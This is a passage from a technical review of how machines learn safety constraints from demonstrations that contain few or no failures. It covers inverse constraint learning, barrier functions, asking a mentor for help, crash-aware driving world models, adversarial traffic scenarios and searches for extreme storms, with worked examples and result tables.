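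A constraint inferred from the car rules out no route that is safe for the truck, which is less agile. If the car cannot be sure of avoiding a crash from some state, the truck can't either, so every route that is safe for the truck already stays out of the car's tube. Qadri and colleagues expect a constraint from a moderately agile system, like the car, to make a less agile one too cautious even with a new tube, but this does not follow from their definitions.

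A constraint transferred in the other direction, from a less agile system to a more agile one, can be too strict. A car with the truck's constraint has to start braking at 50 metres when 25 would be enough. Sometimes the constraint rules out every policy. For example, two pillars may be far enough apart for an agile robot to pass between them, while a clumsy robot's tubes around the pillars overlap and close the gap. If the only way to the goal is through that gap, the agile robot can't reach the goal under the clumsy robot's constraint.

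Real machines often cannot be ranked this way. If one brakes better and another steers better, neither tube contains the other, and a constraint transferred directly between them can be too cautious in some places and too permissive in others.

As future work, Qadri and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations under several kinds of dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and forbidding only the states that all of the constraints forbid. This intersection should be closer to the failure set. But with the car and the truck, it is just the car's tube, which still extends 25 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second. Shrinking it further would require demonstrations from a vehicle that brakes better than the car. The intersection also permits any failure state that even one constraint misses. If each of ten learned constraints independently misses 5% of the failure set, their intersection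 misses about 40%.

Research on rewards gives some support to varying the dynamics. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that demonstrations under one set of dynamics, however many, leave parts of the reward undetermined, and that two sufficiently different sets can be enough to resolve the ambiguity. Their algorithm first cycles through the available dynamics, then requests the demonstrations expected to be most informative. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. However, two sets of dynamics are not generally enough to identify a forbidden region, as the car and truck example shows.

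### Forbidding a state or penalising it

A constraint may also have to hold when the reward changes. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, an older method related to constraint learning, infers a reward from an expert's behaviour and can represent a danger as a penalty. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with learning an explicit constraint.

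Reward correction merges the cost c and the multiplier λ from the constraint-learning game into a single term Δr, chosen so that the expert's behaviour is optimal for r + Δr. It learns faster because it has less to estimate. Yue and colleagues' upper bound on the number of samples is larger for explicit constraints by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount per step. This factor is about 11 for γ = 0.7 and 10,000 for γ = 0.99. Learning explicit constraints takes more samples because it requires finding out which of the actions the expert avoided would have earned more reward.

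The drawback appears when the reward changes. In one of their examples, an agent starts at the bottom of a grid with two columns and five rows. The goal is at the top of the same column, and a forbidden cell lies halfway up. The goal is worth 10, and each step of delay multiplies its value by 0.7. To explain why the expert goes around the forbidden cell, reward correction can give that cell a penalty of 3. One step below the cell, the agent then faces this choice:

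| Reward at the goal | Value of going straight on | Value of the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 × 10 − 3 = 1.9 | 0.24 × 10 = 2.4 |
| 20 | 0.49 × 20 − 3 = 6.8 | 0.24 × 20 = 4.8 |

Once the goal is worth more than about 12, the agent goes straight through the forbidden cell. (In the paper's version, some moves also become unreliable, which reduces the value of the detour to 4.0.) A larger penalty would only raise this threshold, whereas a ban on the cell holds for any reward.

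The experiments supported this. Yue and colleagues learned constraints and corrections in four grids where the goal was worth 1, then tested them with the goal worth 2 to 15 and twice as many random moves. The corrections led to policies that entered forbidden cells, while the explicit constraints kept the agent out of them. In a simulated running robot, a 10% increase in reward and some noise in the observations were enough to make the corrections fail.

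*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that a reward with the constraint folded into it may not generalise to other dynamics or other constraints. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) proves that inverse reinforcement learning cannot guarantee safety. Its method, CoCoRL, instead identifies safe policies without using the reward. If two experts each stay within a limit on expected cost, so does any mixture of their behaviour. CoCoRL therefore permits policies that match some mixture of the demonstrations on the features that determine cost. It can't approve any other policy, even a harmless one.

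The guarantee for explicit constraints holds only for absolute bans, and only for actions that are both tempting and forbidden in both the old and new environments. If the rule is instead a budget for total cost, the guarantee can fail when the dynamics change. Suppose that crossing a cell has a true cost of 1 and the budget is 0.8. A learned cost of 0.85 is enough to explain why the expert never crosses. If the agent slips aside on 10% of attempts in the new environment, the expected cost of trying is 0.765 under the learned cost, which is within the budget, but the true expected cost is 0.9, which is over it.

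None of this contradicts the result about tubes. The agents in the grids move one cell at a time and have no momentum, so the experiments give much more evidence about what happens when the reward changes than about what happens when the machine changes.

### What avoidance cannot reveal

If all the drivers' destinations are along the road, a frozen lake leaves no trace in the demonstrations, like a forbidden cell in a third row of the warehouse. Under Yue and colleagues' conditions, an avoided action gets extra cost only if it would have earned more reward than the expert's action, so the lake gets no more cost than the road. The classifier in Qadri and colleagues' theorem would mark the lake as forbidden because the expert never visited it. The results differ only because the two methods rest on different assumptions about why nobody went there. If a shop opens on the far shore, the first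 method may send a car onto thin ice, while the second will keep cars off the lake even when the ice is a metre thick.

Habits, such as braking too early, cause the opposite error by making the learned constraint too cautious. Yang and Sibai (2025) acknowledge this problem in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*. They use a learned constraint to label states as safe or unsafe, then train a safety filter on the labels. A *safety filter* is a program that changes a planned action only when the action would be unsafe. In four simulated systems, their filters did almost as well as filters trained on correct labels. But the experts in those tests were programs with a correct safety filter, so they had no such habits.

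Too much caution can be dangerous. A car that learns from a driver who never uses the hard shoulder of a motorway may infer that the shoulder is forbidden, and may then fail to swerve onto it in an emergency.

Inferring a constraint is easier if we know how the expert makes decisions. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that infer constraints from the actions of other robots with safety filters. Knowing the filter's structure makes it possible to work backwards from the filtered action to the constraint, and the paper gives conditions under which this succeeds. We don't have a similar specification of how human drivers make decisions.

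People may also pass up an option because they never considered it. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they didn't notice the cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In one of their simulations, the best route avoided lava but did not end at a goal. The person considered only routes that did, so they demonstrated a long route through some lava. The robot assumed that the person had seen and rejected the lava-free route, and badly misjudged what the person wanted. In the worst cases, such a mistake can lead a robot to believe the opposite of the truth.

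Experts who deliberately avoid a danger still rely on their own idea of what the machine can do. McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, modelled people who supervise robots and step in when a collision seems likely. They used data on when supervisors stepped in to estimate how sharply each supervisor believed the robots could turn. Robots that respected the supervisor's idea of safety caused significantly fewer needless interventions. But to keep the learned constraint safe, the researchers had to assume that supervisors do not overestimate the robots' agility. If a driver believes a car can slow by 10 metres per second every second, when its real limit is 8, the driver will think 20 metres is enough to stop from 20 metres per second. The car needs 25 metres, so a constraint inferred from the driver's intentions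 would be 5 metres too short.

Hazards that no expert knows about are the hardest to find. If the insulation above row 2 of the warehouse sheds asbestos, workers who don't know about it will push their carts through the dust every day. The illness may take decades to appear and will not be in the log of cart movements. A constraint learner will therefore treat every cell in row 2 as safe, and more demonstrations from the same workers will not change that.

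## Treating unfamiliar situations as dangerous

Most constraint learning relies on a known reward, but coverage methods need neither a reward nor any failures. They estimate which states the safe data covers and treat all others as dangerous. This is a form of *one-class classification*, which draws a boundary around examples of one kind without having any examples of the other. These methods rule out the frozen lake from the previous section, but they also rule out an empty car park beside it where nobody has driven.

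Because the data contains almost no failures, this approach relies on two assumptions. It assumes that states outside the data are dangerous, which is often false but usually errs towards caution. It also assumes that states close to the data are safe, which can lead to disaster when it is false.

### A barrier around the data

A *control barrier function* gives each state a number h that is positive inside a safe region, zero on its edge and negative outside. At every state in the region, the machine must have an action available for which

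rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The machine may head for the edge while h is large, but it has to approach more slowly as h shrinks, and at h = 0 it can go no further.

The function h = d − v²/16 works for the car in the previous section, which can slow by 8 metres per second every second. Here d is the distance to the wall and v is the speed. With α = 1 per second and a speed of 20 metres per second, h is 20 at 45 metres from the wall, and the car may coast. At 30 metres, h is 5 and the car must slow by at least 6 metres per second every second. At 25 metres, h is 0 and the car must brake fully.

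An engineer can write down this function because the wall's position is known. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) instead learn one from safe behaviour, for machines with known dynamics. They draw a ball of fixed radius around every recorded state, and the balls together form the covered region. They sample points in a thin layer just outside this region and label them unsafe, although nobody has seen anything go wrong there. They then fit a smooth function that is negative in the layer and positive at the recorded states, except those too near the edge. The function must also satisfy the inequality at each recorded state when the machine takes the expert's action.

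Robey and colleagues proved that such a function can keep the machine inside the covered region if the samples are dense enough. In one experiment, they required h to be at most −0.3 at the labelled points, and every other point in the layer was within 0.033 of a labelled point. That is close enough to keep h negative throughout the layer if h changes by less than 9 per unit of distance. But the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. At ten points per dimension, two dimensions require 100 points, and the six that describe the positions and headings of two aircraft require a million.

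The proof assumes that the balls contain no failures, so someone has to choose a small enough radius. If a driver passes 10 centimetres from a cliff and the radius is 50 centimetres, part of the covered region is over the drop.

The same experiment illustrates the opposite error. The expert circled a central point, and the learned safe set was a ring between about 0.23 and 0.4 from that point. The real limits were at a distance of 1, so the area inside the ring was harmless. Robey and colleagues suggest leaving an enclosed area unlabelled if a machine starting there would have to cross the learned safe set to reach any danger. That requires knowing that the enclosed area contains no danger, which can't be learned from the expert's path alone, just as cars follow the same path around a roundabout whether the middle is grass or a pond.

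### Labelling only what the expert had reason to enter

Later methods look for unsafe examples elsewhere. ROCBF, which Lindemann, Robey and colleagues present in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (2021), treats recorded states at the edge of the data as unsafe. It allows for errors in the dynamics model and the sensors, and they tested it on camera images in a driving simulator. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (2023) instead treats states as unsafe if they would follow from actions the expert was unlikely to take. It does not guarantee that the machine will stay in familiar situations.

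Both methods can mislabel safe states. When Yang and Sibai tested them on an inverted pendulum, a pole that must be kept balanced upright, ROCBF misclassified states near the upright position as the edge of the data. The other method labelled states as unsafe right next to ones the expert had visited, because the state space is so small that even an unusual action leads to a familiar state.

Yang and Sibai narrow the search for dangerous states with a *reference controller*, a program that steers toward the goal without accounting for safety. They assume that the expert acts as this controller would, except where doing so would be dangerous. A state is therefore suspect if the controller would enter it and the expert avoided it, but not necessarily if neither had reason to visit it. The reference controller serves the same purpose as the known reward in constraint learning.

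The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision, followed by the share that reached the goal.

| System | ROCBF | Yang and Sibai | Trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a plane | 0%, 10% | 0%, 81% | 0%, 86% |
| Inverted pendulum | 5%, 95% | 0.2%, 99.8% | 0.6%, 99.4% |
| Car | 69%, 6% | 2%, 98% | 0.3%, 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 75%, 0% | 17%, 77% | 1.5%, 98% |

Results were weakest on the quadrotor, partly because of a shortcut in training. Without the shortcut, collisions fell to 9%. With the reference controller, the method still depended on how well the demonstrations covered the space. In the planar task, the demonstrations were concentrated around the obstacle, so the learned constraint also ruled out open space far from it.

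### Learning to return to familiar states

SafeQIL, the algorithm that Papadopoulos and Vouros developed, builds caution into the values an agent learns. It uses the task's rewards but does not try to infer a constraint from them. A network estimates the probability φ that a state belongs with the demonstrated ones, and the agent in effect learns from

φ × task reward + (1 − φ) × log φ

With a task reward of 1, the agent receives 0.89 per step in a state with φ = 0.9 and −1.97 in a state with φ = 0.1. An agent that strays keeps receiving low rewards until it returns, so actions that lead back to familiar states have higher value than actions that lead further away. SafeQIL also lowers the estimated value of an unfamiliar state if it exceeds that of the most similar demonstrated state, because an overestimate could draw the agent into states nobody has tried.

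Papadopoulos and Vouros tested it on four simulated tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of environments with safety rules. For each task, people recorded 40 demonstrations by keyboard, none of which violated the rules. In the table, return is the total task reward per episode and cost measures violations.

| Task | Human return | Unconstrained agent: return, cost | SafeQIL: return, cost |
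|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among obstacles | 11.4 | 27.5, 49 | 5.3, 34 |
| Circle within boundaries | 24.3 | 58.8, 392 | 27.1, 29 |
| Press buttons | 14.1 | 19.5, 299 | −3.8, 70 |
| Push an object | 7.5 | 1.5, 245 | −0.6, 57 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by between 30% and 92%, but its cost was never close to the humans' zero, and its return was lower than theirs on three of the four tasks. VICRL, a constraint-learning method, did better at circling, with a cost of 5 and nearly the same return, but its return on the button task was −14.

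The penalty for unfamiliar states seems to matter more than the cap on their value. On the goal task, removing the penalty raised the cost from 34 to 45. Removing the cap lowered the average cost to 29 but made the results vary more between training runs.

Performance generally got worse when Papadopoulos and Vouros used two, four and eight times as many demonstrations, even though more demonstrations should make more states familiar. They suspect that the demonstrators' habits drifted between sessions and produced conflicting examples for similar states.

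### Asking for help

SafeQIL's agent learns to come back by straying many times in a simulator, but outside a simulator, coming back may be impossible. Suppose an agent faces two untried actions, one of which leads to permanent success and the other to permanent ruin. Its past observations would be the same if the two were swapped, so whatever probability it gives each action, it will choose ruin at least half the time in one of the two versions. If errors were reversible, it could try both actions and keep the better one, but here they aren't, so no learner can guarantee safety without help or prior knowledge.

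Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give the agent a mentor. In each round the agent sees a situation x and either acts or asks, in which case the mentor shows what they would do. The mentor must always be available and must follow a fixed policy m, which need not be the best one. That policy has to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples. The mentor's answers must also carry over to similar situations:

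|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

Here μ(x, a) is the probability of avoiding disaster after action a in situation x, and L is a constant. If the agent is in a situation close to one the mentor faced, copying the mentor's action adds little risk. The agent never observes μ.

The algorithm gradually learns to predict the mentor's action, occasionally asking for help at random to improve its predictions. Before acting on a prediction, it looks through the past situations where it asked for help because they were unfamiliar, and finds the nearest one in which the mentor chose the predicted action. If the distance to that situation is above a threshold ε, it asks for help. Otherwise it acts, and a wrong prediction adds at most Lε to the risk of disaster. If L is 0.1 and ε is 0.01, the added risk is at most one in a thousand.

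As the planned number of rounds grows, wrong predictions become rare enough, and each adds little enough risk, that the total added risk shrinks towards zero. The agent's chance of getting through all the rounds without a disaster therefore approaches the mentor's, while the share of rounds in which it asks for help also falls towards zero. The guarantee is only relative to the mentor, so if the mentor pushes carts through asbestos dust, the agent will too.

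Help is not enough if the mentor's policy has no learnable pattern. Plaut and colleagues prove this by dividing the range of situations into many sections, each with its own correct action that reveals nothing about the others. With 10,000 sections, a million rounds and L = 1, an agent that asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 90% of sections and will make about 450,000 wrong choices. Each wrong choice adds an average risk of only one in 40,000, but the agent's chance of surviving them all is less than one in 50,000, while the mentor would face no risk in the same rounds.

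An agent can avoid disaster by never doing anything useful, so a follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), adds rewards. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and acts independently, so an agent that ruins its prospects early doesn't score well just by acting well afterwards. The average gap in reward per round still goes to zero.

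The number of questions grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds and n the number of measurements that describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, a million rounds take about 32,000 questions if n is 1 and 530,000 if n is 10. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also needs perfect measurements of how similar two situations are, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar ones.

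### Two errors and one threshold

A machine that mistakes an unfamiliar but safe situation for a dangerous one loses whatever it could have achieved there, unless it can ask a mentor. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) trains a barrier function by treating the expert's states as safe and the learner's own as unsafe. In a simulated maze, adding the barrier to a planning algorithm reduced collisions from 12.3% to zero, but average reward fell from 0.455 to 0.338.

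Vishwakarma and colleagues then ran 20 trials of each method on a real robot. Two versions with the barrier had no collisions, but one reached the goal 13 times and the other only once. Without the barrier, the same algorithms collided 6 and 10 times and never reached the goal, so caution does not fully explain the failures to reach it. However, they warn that the method can suppress safe behaviour that is rare in the demonstrations.

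The more dangerous error is to assume a state is safe because it looks familiar. Plaut and colleagues compare a 3 mm spot on an X-ray with a 3.1 mm spot, which would usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, they argue, a good measure of similarity would rate the two spots as very different. That is true, but building such a measure requires knowing about the jump, which a record of harmless spots would not show.

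Measuring unfamiliarity by distance from recorded states works even less well when the record omits a variable that affects safety. Suppose a car has taken a bend safely a hundred times at 60 km/h, and its log contains position and speed but not temperature. On the first icy morning, the distance to the nearest recorded state at that speed is zero, so the bend looks familiar even though it is now more dangerous. The theory of asking for help excludes such cases by assuming that the agent can observe the full state.

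Elsewhere, the threshold sets the trade-off between refusing to act when it is safe and acting when it is dangerous. For example, a machine might face 1,000 new situations, 980 safe and 20 dangerous, and refuse to act whenever the nearest recorded state is further away than the threshold.

| Threshold | Safe situations blocked | Dangerous situations allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 280 | 2 |
| 2 | 80 | 5 |
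| 3 | 20 | 10 |

Tightening the threshold from 3 to 2 blocks 60 more safe situations and stops 5 more dangerous ones, so it is worthwhile if letting a danger through is more than 12 times as bad as a needless refusal. Tightening it from 2 to 1 blocks another 200 safe situations and stops 3 more dangerous ones, so letting a danger through would have to be more than 67 times as bad. If the two remaining dangerous situations are like the icy bend, only a machine that refuses everything will stop them.

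A developer can estimate the middle column from safe data alone, by setting some of it aside and counting how much of that portion the machine would block. Estimating the last column requires dangerous examples. Yang and Sibai, whose results depended heavily on a similar threshold, suggest trying a range of values and keeping the best. They could count collisions because their simulators contained obstacles.

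## Prediction models trained on safe endings, and ways to supply the missing disasters

A developer who has no dangerous examples might try to predict them with a *world model*, which takes a situation and a proposed action and predicts what will follow. In driving, the input is usually a camera image and a planned path for the car, and the output is a video of the next few seconds. A planning program can compare the videos for several paths before choosing a path. This helps only if the model predicts a crash when a path leads to one, but most driving world models learn from records in which almost every conflict ended safely.

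### How a model learns that danger ends well

Suppose a log records 1,000 times when a pedestrian stepped out in front of a test car. The driver braked in 990 of them, and the pedestrian jumped back in the other 10. A model trained on this log can learn that cars follow their planned paths, that pedestrians mostly keep walking, and that cars and pedestrians never touch.

Suppose a planning program uses the model to predict what will happen if the car drives on while a pedestrian is crossing. The three regularities can't all hold, and only the last had no exceptions in the log, so the model is likely to predict something that breaks one of the other two. Its video may show the car slowing down, although the plan was to drive on, or the pedestrian getting out of the way.

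In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) described the predictions of models trained only on expert driving as "consistently safe yet inaccurate imaginations". When they instructed Vista, an existing world model, to steer off the road, the video it generated did not follow the instruction.

### A test on 100 real crashes

In November 2026, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison measured the effect in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*. They took 100 dashcam videos of collisions involving the filming car and started predictions about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before impact. Each model received one video frame and the path the car actually took, but no information about how other road users would move. People who did not know which model had made each video then judged whether it showed a collision.

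Starting half a second before impact, Vista predicted the collision in 9% of the scenes and GEM, another existing model, in 12%. Both did even worse from the earlier starting points. Uncertainty about the distant future cannot explain failures this close to a crash.

The researchers sorted the other videos by how the crash failed to happen. Most often, the filming car left the specified path, for example by slowing down or stopping. In another common group, the two vehicles moved at similar speeds, so the gap between them never closed, or the scene froze. These two groups made up nearly two thirds of the scenes for both models. In the rest, the other road user changed speed or direction, or faded out of the picture. In one recording, a van crosses the car's path and the two collide. In Vista's version the van vanishes, and in GEM's the filming car stops.

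Predictions can also be wrong because the footage given to the model lacks the necessary information. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, asked two world models what a camera would have recorded if its car had driven differently. They used CARLA, a driving simulator that can replay the same traffic with a different action, so they knew the right answer. In one case, a red car pulled out of a side street after the point where the prediction began. It would have pulled out whatever the camera car did, but the predicted video left it out because the model had only the earlier footage. More crash videos in training would not fix this. The problem is less likely to affect the Wisconsin test at half a second than at two seconds, when the other vehicle may still be out of sight.

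### Adding crashes to the training data

To fix this, the Wisconsin researchers trained a model on crashes as well. They trained a general video generator on 7,700 clips of routine driving, 6,194 crash clips from a collection of dashcam accidents, and 1,745 uneventful clips from earlier in the same dashcam videos. They called the result a *neutral world model*. The 100 test crashes came from a separate part of the collection.

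They also changed how training counts errors. A pedestrian may fill only 2% of the picture, so a model that replaces the pedestrian with empty road still gets 98% of it right. The researchers therefore multiplied the squared error at each position in the video by

W = 1 + A

where A is positive inside boxes drawn around other road users and close to zero elsewhere. Errors in the background count as before, while errors in the movements of other road users count more.

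| Share of videos that show a collision | Vista | GEM | Neutral world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 real crashes, from 0.5 seconds before impact | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| 50 routine clips from the dashcam collection | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| 100 clips of routine driving from another dataset | at most 1% | at most 1% | at most 1% |

The second row matters because a model could score well on the first by predicting a crash whenever a video looks like dashcam footage. The neutral world model clearly does more than that, but with four false collisions in 50 clips, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 19%. If one situation in 10,000 in ordinary traffic is half a second from a crash, even a 1% rate would mean more than 100 false alarms for each crash the model correctly predicted.

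The routine dashcam clips end before anything abnormal begins, so they also leave out the hardest cases, which are dangerous situations that somebody resolved. An accident collection has the survivorship problem in reverse, because a conflict normally gets in only if it ended in a crash. A model trained on such a collection may learn that every serious conflict ends badly, and the routine clips would not reveal the mistake.

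Another possible source of error is that the path given to each model continued past the moment of impact, so a sudden stop in it may have been a clue to a crash. All three models received this clue, but only the neutral world model had trained on crashes and could have learned what it meant.

### Choosing a path from the predictions

The researchers next used the predicted videos to choose between possible paths. A program detects the other road users in each video and gives the path a score:

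R = S × (5T + 5P + 2C) / 12

T measures how long the car keeps a safe distance, P measures whether it makes appropriate progress, and C measures how comfortable the ride is. S is 1 if nothing comes within half a metre of the car. Otherwise, S is half the fraction of the four-second video that passes before something comes that close. If that happens after one second, S is 0.5 × 1/4 = 0.125, which cuts the score by seven eighths.

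They tested this on 200 scenes from NAVSIM, a driving benchmark. In each scene, two driving programs had proposed different paths, one scoring above 0.9 on the benchmark and the other below 0.2. Always choosing the better path would have averaged 0.959. The neutral world model's choices averaged 0.783 and Vista's 0.637. These averages imply that the neutral world model led to the better path in roughly 77% to 82% of scenes and Vista in 58% to 66%, compared with 50% for random choice.

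The last test used a Ford electric van and a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart. In six trials in February and March 2026, a person drove the van slowly along a controlled route while the dummy crossed its path, sometimes from behind a parked vehicle and sometimes in snow. From each trial, the researchers picked five moments before the dummy began to cross and five after. For each moment, they used the models to choose between driving on and braking, and counted the driver's action as correct.

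| Stage | Correct choices with Vista | Correct choices with the neutral world model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the dummy begins to cross | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| After the dummy begins to cross | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

All three of the neutral world model's errors were decisions to brake just before the crossing began. The result is encouraging because the model was not trained on footage from the van, but 60 moments from six similar trials provide much less evidence than 60 independent tests would. The model also never controlled the van, and it takes about 23 seconds to generate a video, which is far too long for a moving vehicle.

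This solution depended on thousands of real accidents recorded on video. Nobody has a similar collection for a new type of aircraft, or for a storm worse than any on record. In such cases, the missing disasters have to come from a simulation.

### Changing recorded traffic until it crashes

One way to generate a disaster is to alter a recording in which nothing went wrong. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) presents STRIVE, which starts from a recorded traffic scene and searches for movements of the other vehicles that make the driving program under test crash its car.

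If the search cared only about crashing, it could have other cars chase the target like missiles. STRIVE therefore uses a model trained on real traffic to estimate how probable each vehicle's movements are. The search minimises the sum of four terms:

distance to the target + improbability of the movements + departure from the recording + other collisions

The first two terms conflict because the traffic model's training data contained no collisions, so Rempe and colleagues found it difficult to produce a crash while heavily penalising improbable movements. They solved this by relaxing the penalty for vehicles close to hitting the target. When one vehicle is 2 metres from the target and another is 6 metres away, the formula multiplies the nearer vehicle's penalty by about 0.02 and the other's by 0.98. The penalty therefore hardly limits improbable movements by the nearer vehicle, whose behaviour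 most needs checking.

Simple equations for steering and acceleration still prevent that vehicle from moving in ways no car could. A second search then looks for a path that would have let the target avoid the crash. If there isn't one, the scene is no use for improving the driving program.

The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) calls balancing danger and realism the central challenge for such methods. According to *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026), searching only for danger can produce unrealistic behaviour, while strict demands for realism can make the attacks less effective. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) shows examples of obvious failures from two earlier generators, in which vehicles drive off the map.

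*SaFeR* (2026) favours realism by choosing dangerous movements only from those to which a learned traffic model assigns a high probability. The resulting traffic is smooth and looks natural. But real crashes often involve someone doing something improbable, such as driving on the wrong side of the road, and this restriction would tend to exclude such crashes.

STRIVE generates paths, but a video model needs pictures, so the Wisconsin researchers used STRIVE to create dangerous and evasive paths for 158 recorded scenes, then had the neutral world model turn them into video. Vehicles in the videos moved about 96% as far sideways as the paths prescribed, and pedestrians about 84%. This shows that the model can depict a crash when given paths that lead to one, but those paths still have to be realistic.

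### Learning from weaker agents

A well-trained system may fail so rarely that a search for failures has no examples to start from. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. After 300,000 training attempts, it fell about once in 110,000 attempts. Someone who tested it for another 300,000 attempts would have a 6.5% chance of seeing no falls.

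Earlier versions of the humanoid had fallen much more often. Uesato and colleagues used the records from training to teach a network to predict how likely the humanoid was to fall, given its starting position and the stage of training. To find a failure in the final version, they sampled many starting positions, ran the humanoid from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell.

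| System | Attempts to find a failure at random | Attempts with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

These are medians over five versions of each system. Finding a fall took 76 minutes, including the time to train the network, instead of 77 hours.

The method depends on weak and strong versions failing in related ways. Suppose an early version falls in 20% of attempts from a crouch and 2% from an upright position, while the final version falls in 0.01% and 0.001%. The early version's record correctly identifies the crouch as the riskier starting position, even though its failure rates are far higher than the final version's. But if training has introduced a weakness in positions that earlier versions handled well, their failures will direct the search to the wrong positions.

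Uesato and colleagues used the same network to estimate how often the final version fails. They tested risky positions more often and gave each result correspondingly less weight. If a position is ten times as likely to come up in the test as in normal use, a fall from it counts as a tenth of a fall. This technique also works for rare outputs of language models. With the humanoid, the team needed 15,000 attempts instead of 510,000 to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence. If the network doesn't predict some kind of failure, the estimate will often be too low.

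The starting positions are plausible because they come from the same distribution as ordinary ones, but what happens next depends entirely on the simulator.

Researchers now also use weaker agents to supply training data. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the similarly named traffic generator, lets partly trained driving programs make mistakes in two simulators. It adds random errors to the steering and acceleration and records each episode until the simulator ends it, so that a world model can learn what the mistakes lead to. At every step, an expert program records the action it would have taken instead.

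Some of the mistakes are scripted. For example, the script may keep the car accelerating when the expert would brake, but it starts this only while the expert could still stop in time. In CARLA, the resulting system completed 95% of its test routes on average, more than any method Qu and colleagues compared it with.

In *ReSim*, Yang and colleagues took a cruder approach, adding 88,000 simulated clips from CARLA to about four million clips of real driving. Some of the simulated clips showed a car with random steering and speed. The addition reduced the error in following an expert's path from 1.18 to 0.86 on real footage from a different dataset. There was no real footage of the reckless paths to compare with, so they asked people which model's videos looked most realistic and followed the path best. People can notice obvious errors, such as a car melting into a wall, but may miss subtler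 ones, such as a car stopping two metres too soon.

### Searching for a worse storm

Weather forecasters have an advantage over traffic modellers because much of the behaviour of air follows known equations. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for *gray swans*, extreme events that are plausible but have not yet happened. They began with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic to Canada in 2022. They aimed to turn it into a storm like Hurricane Sandy, which swung west and hit the US East Coast in 2012.

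They used NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines physical equations with corrections learned from past weather. It can calculate how a small change in today's weather would affect the pressure at a chosen place two days later. The search uses this to reduce

J = (h − g)² + α × size of the changes + β × weather shift in the first hour

Here h measures the pressure near the place where Sandy came ashore, and g is a very low target pressure. The second term keeps the starting weather close to what really happened, and the third prevents the search from building up noise that would vanish within hours. After 1,000 rounds of small adjustments, the simulated storm turned west and its central pressure fell to 919 hectopascals (hPa), compared with 976 without the adjustments and 940 for the real Sandy. Lower pressure means a stronger storm. Four other hurricanes also became stronger than Sandy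 when Hakim and Agrawal applied the same method to them.

The storm's strength depends heavily on α, which the researcher is free to choose. Making α five times larger gave a minimum pressure of 940 hPa, and setting it to zero gave 896 hPa. Hakim and Agrawal therefore checked the result in several other ways.

First, they ran the altered weather through two finer versions of NeuralGCM, which gave minimum pressures of 927 and 929 hPa. So the storm isn't just a quirk of the coarse version, although all three learned from the same weather records.

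They also compared the simulation with weather balloon measurements. To merge with the hurricane and strengthen it, a mass of cold air had to reach −22°C at an altitude of roughly 5.5 kilometres. The record lows for that date and hour at two Virginia stations, with data going back to the early 1960s, are −21°C and −20°C. The storm therefore needs conditions at or slightly beyond the extremes measured there at that time of year.

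Finally, they made 1,000 random changes to the starting temperatures, about the same size as the ones the search had found. None produced anything close to the target storm. This suggests the storm is very unlikely, but it doesn't give a probability.

The biggest weakness is that the model used for the search can't represent a hurricane's core, because its grid cells are about 300 kilometres wide. In its ordinary forecast, Fiona's pressure stayed around 985 to 990 hPa for most of the period, when the real storm was at 930 to 935. Nobody knows how a realistic core would change the result.

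### Copying the most promising runs

*Rare-event sampling* can generate extreme events and estimate their probabilities. It runs many simulations side by side, and at intervals it copies those heading towards the event and ends those heading away from it. It gives each copy less weight to keep the probabilities correct, so if one run becomes four, each counts as a quarter of the original.

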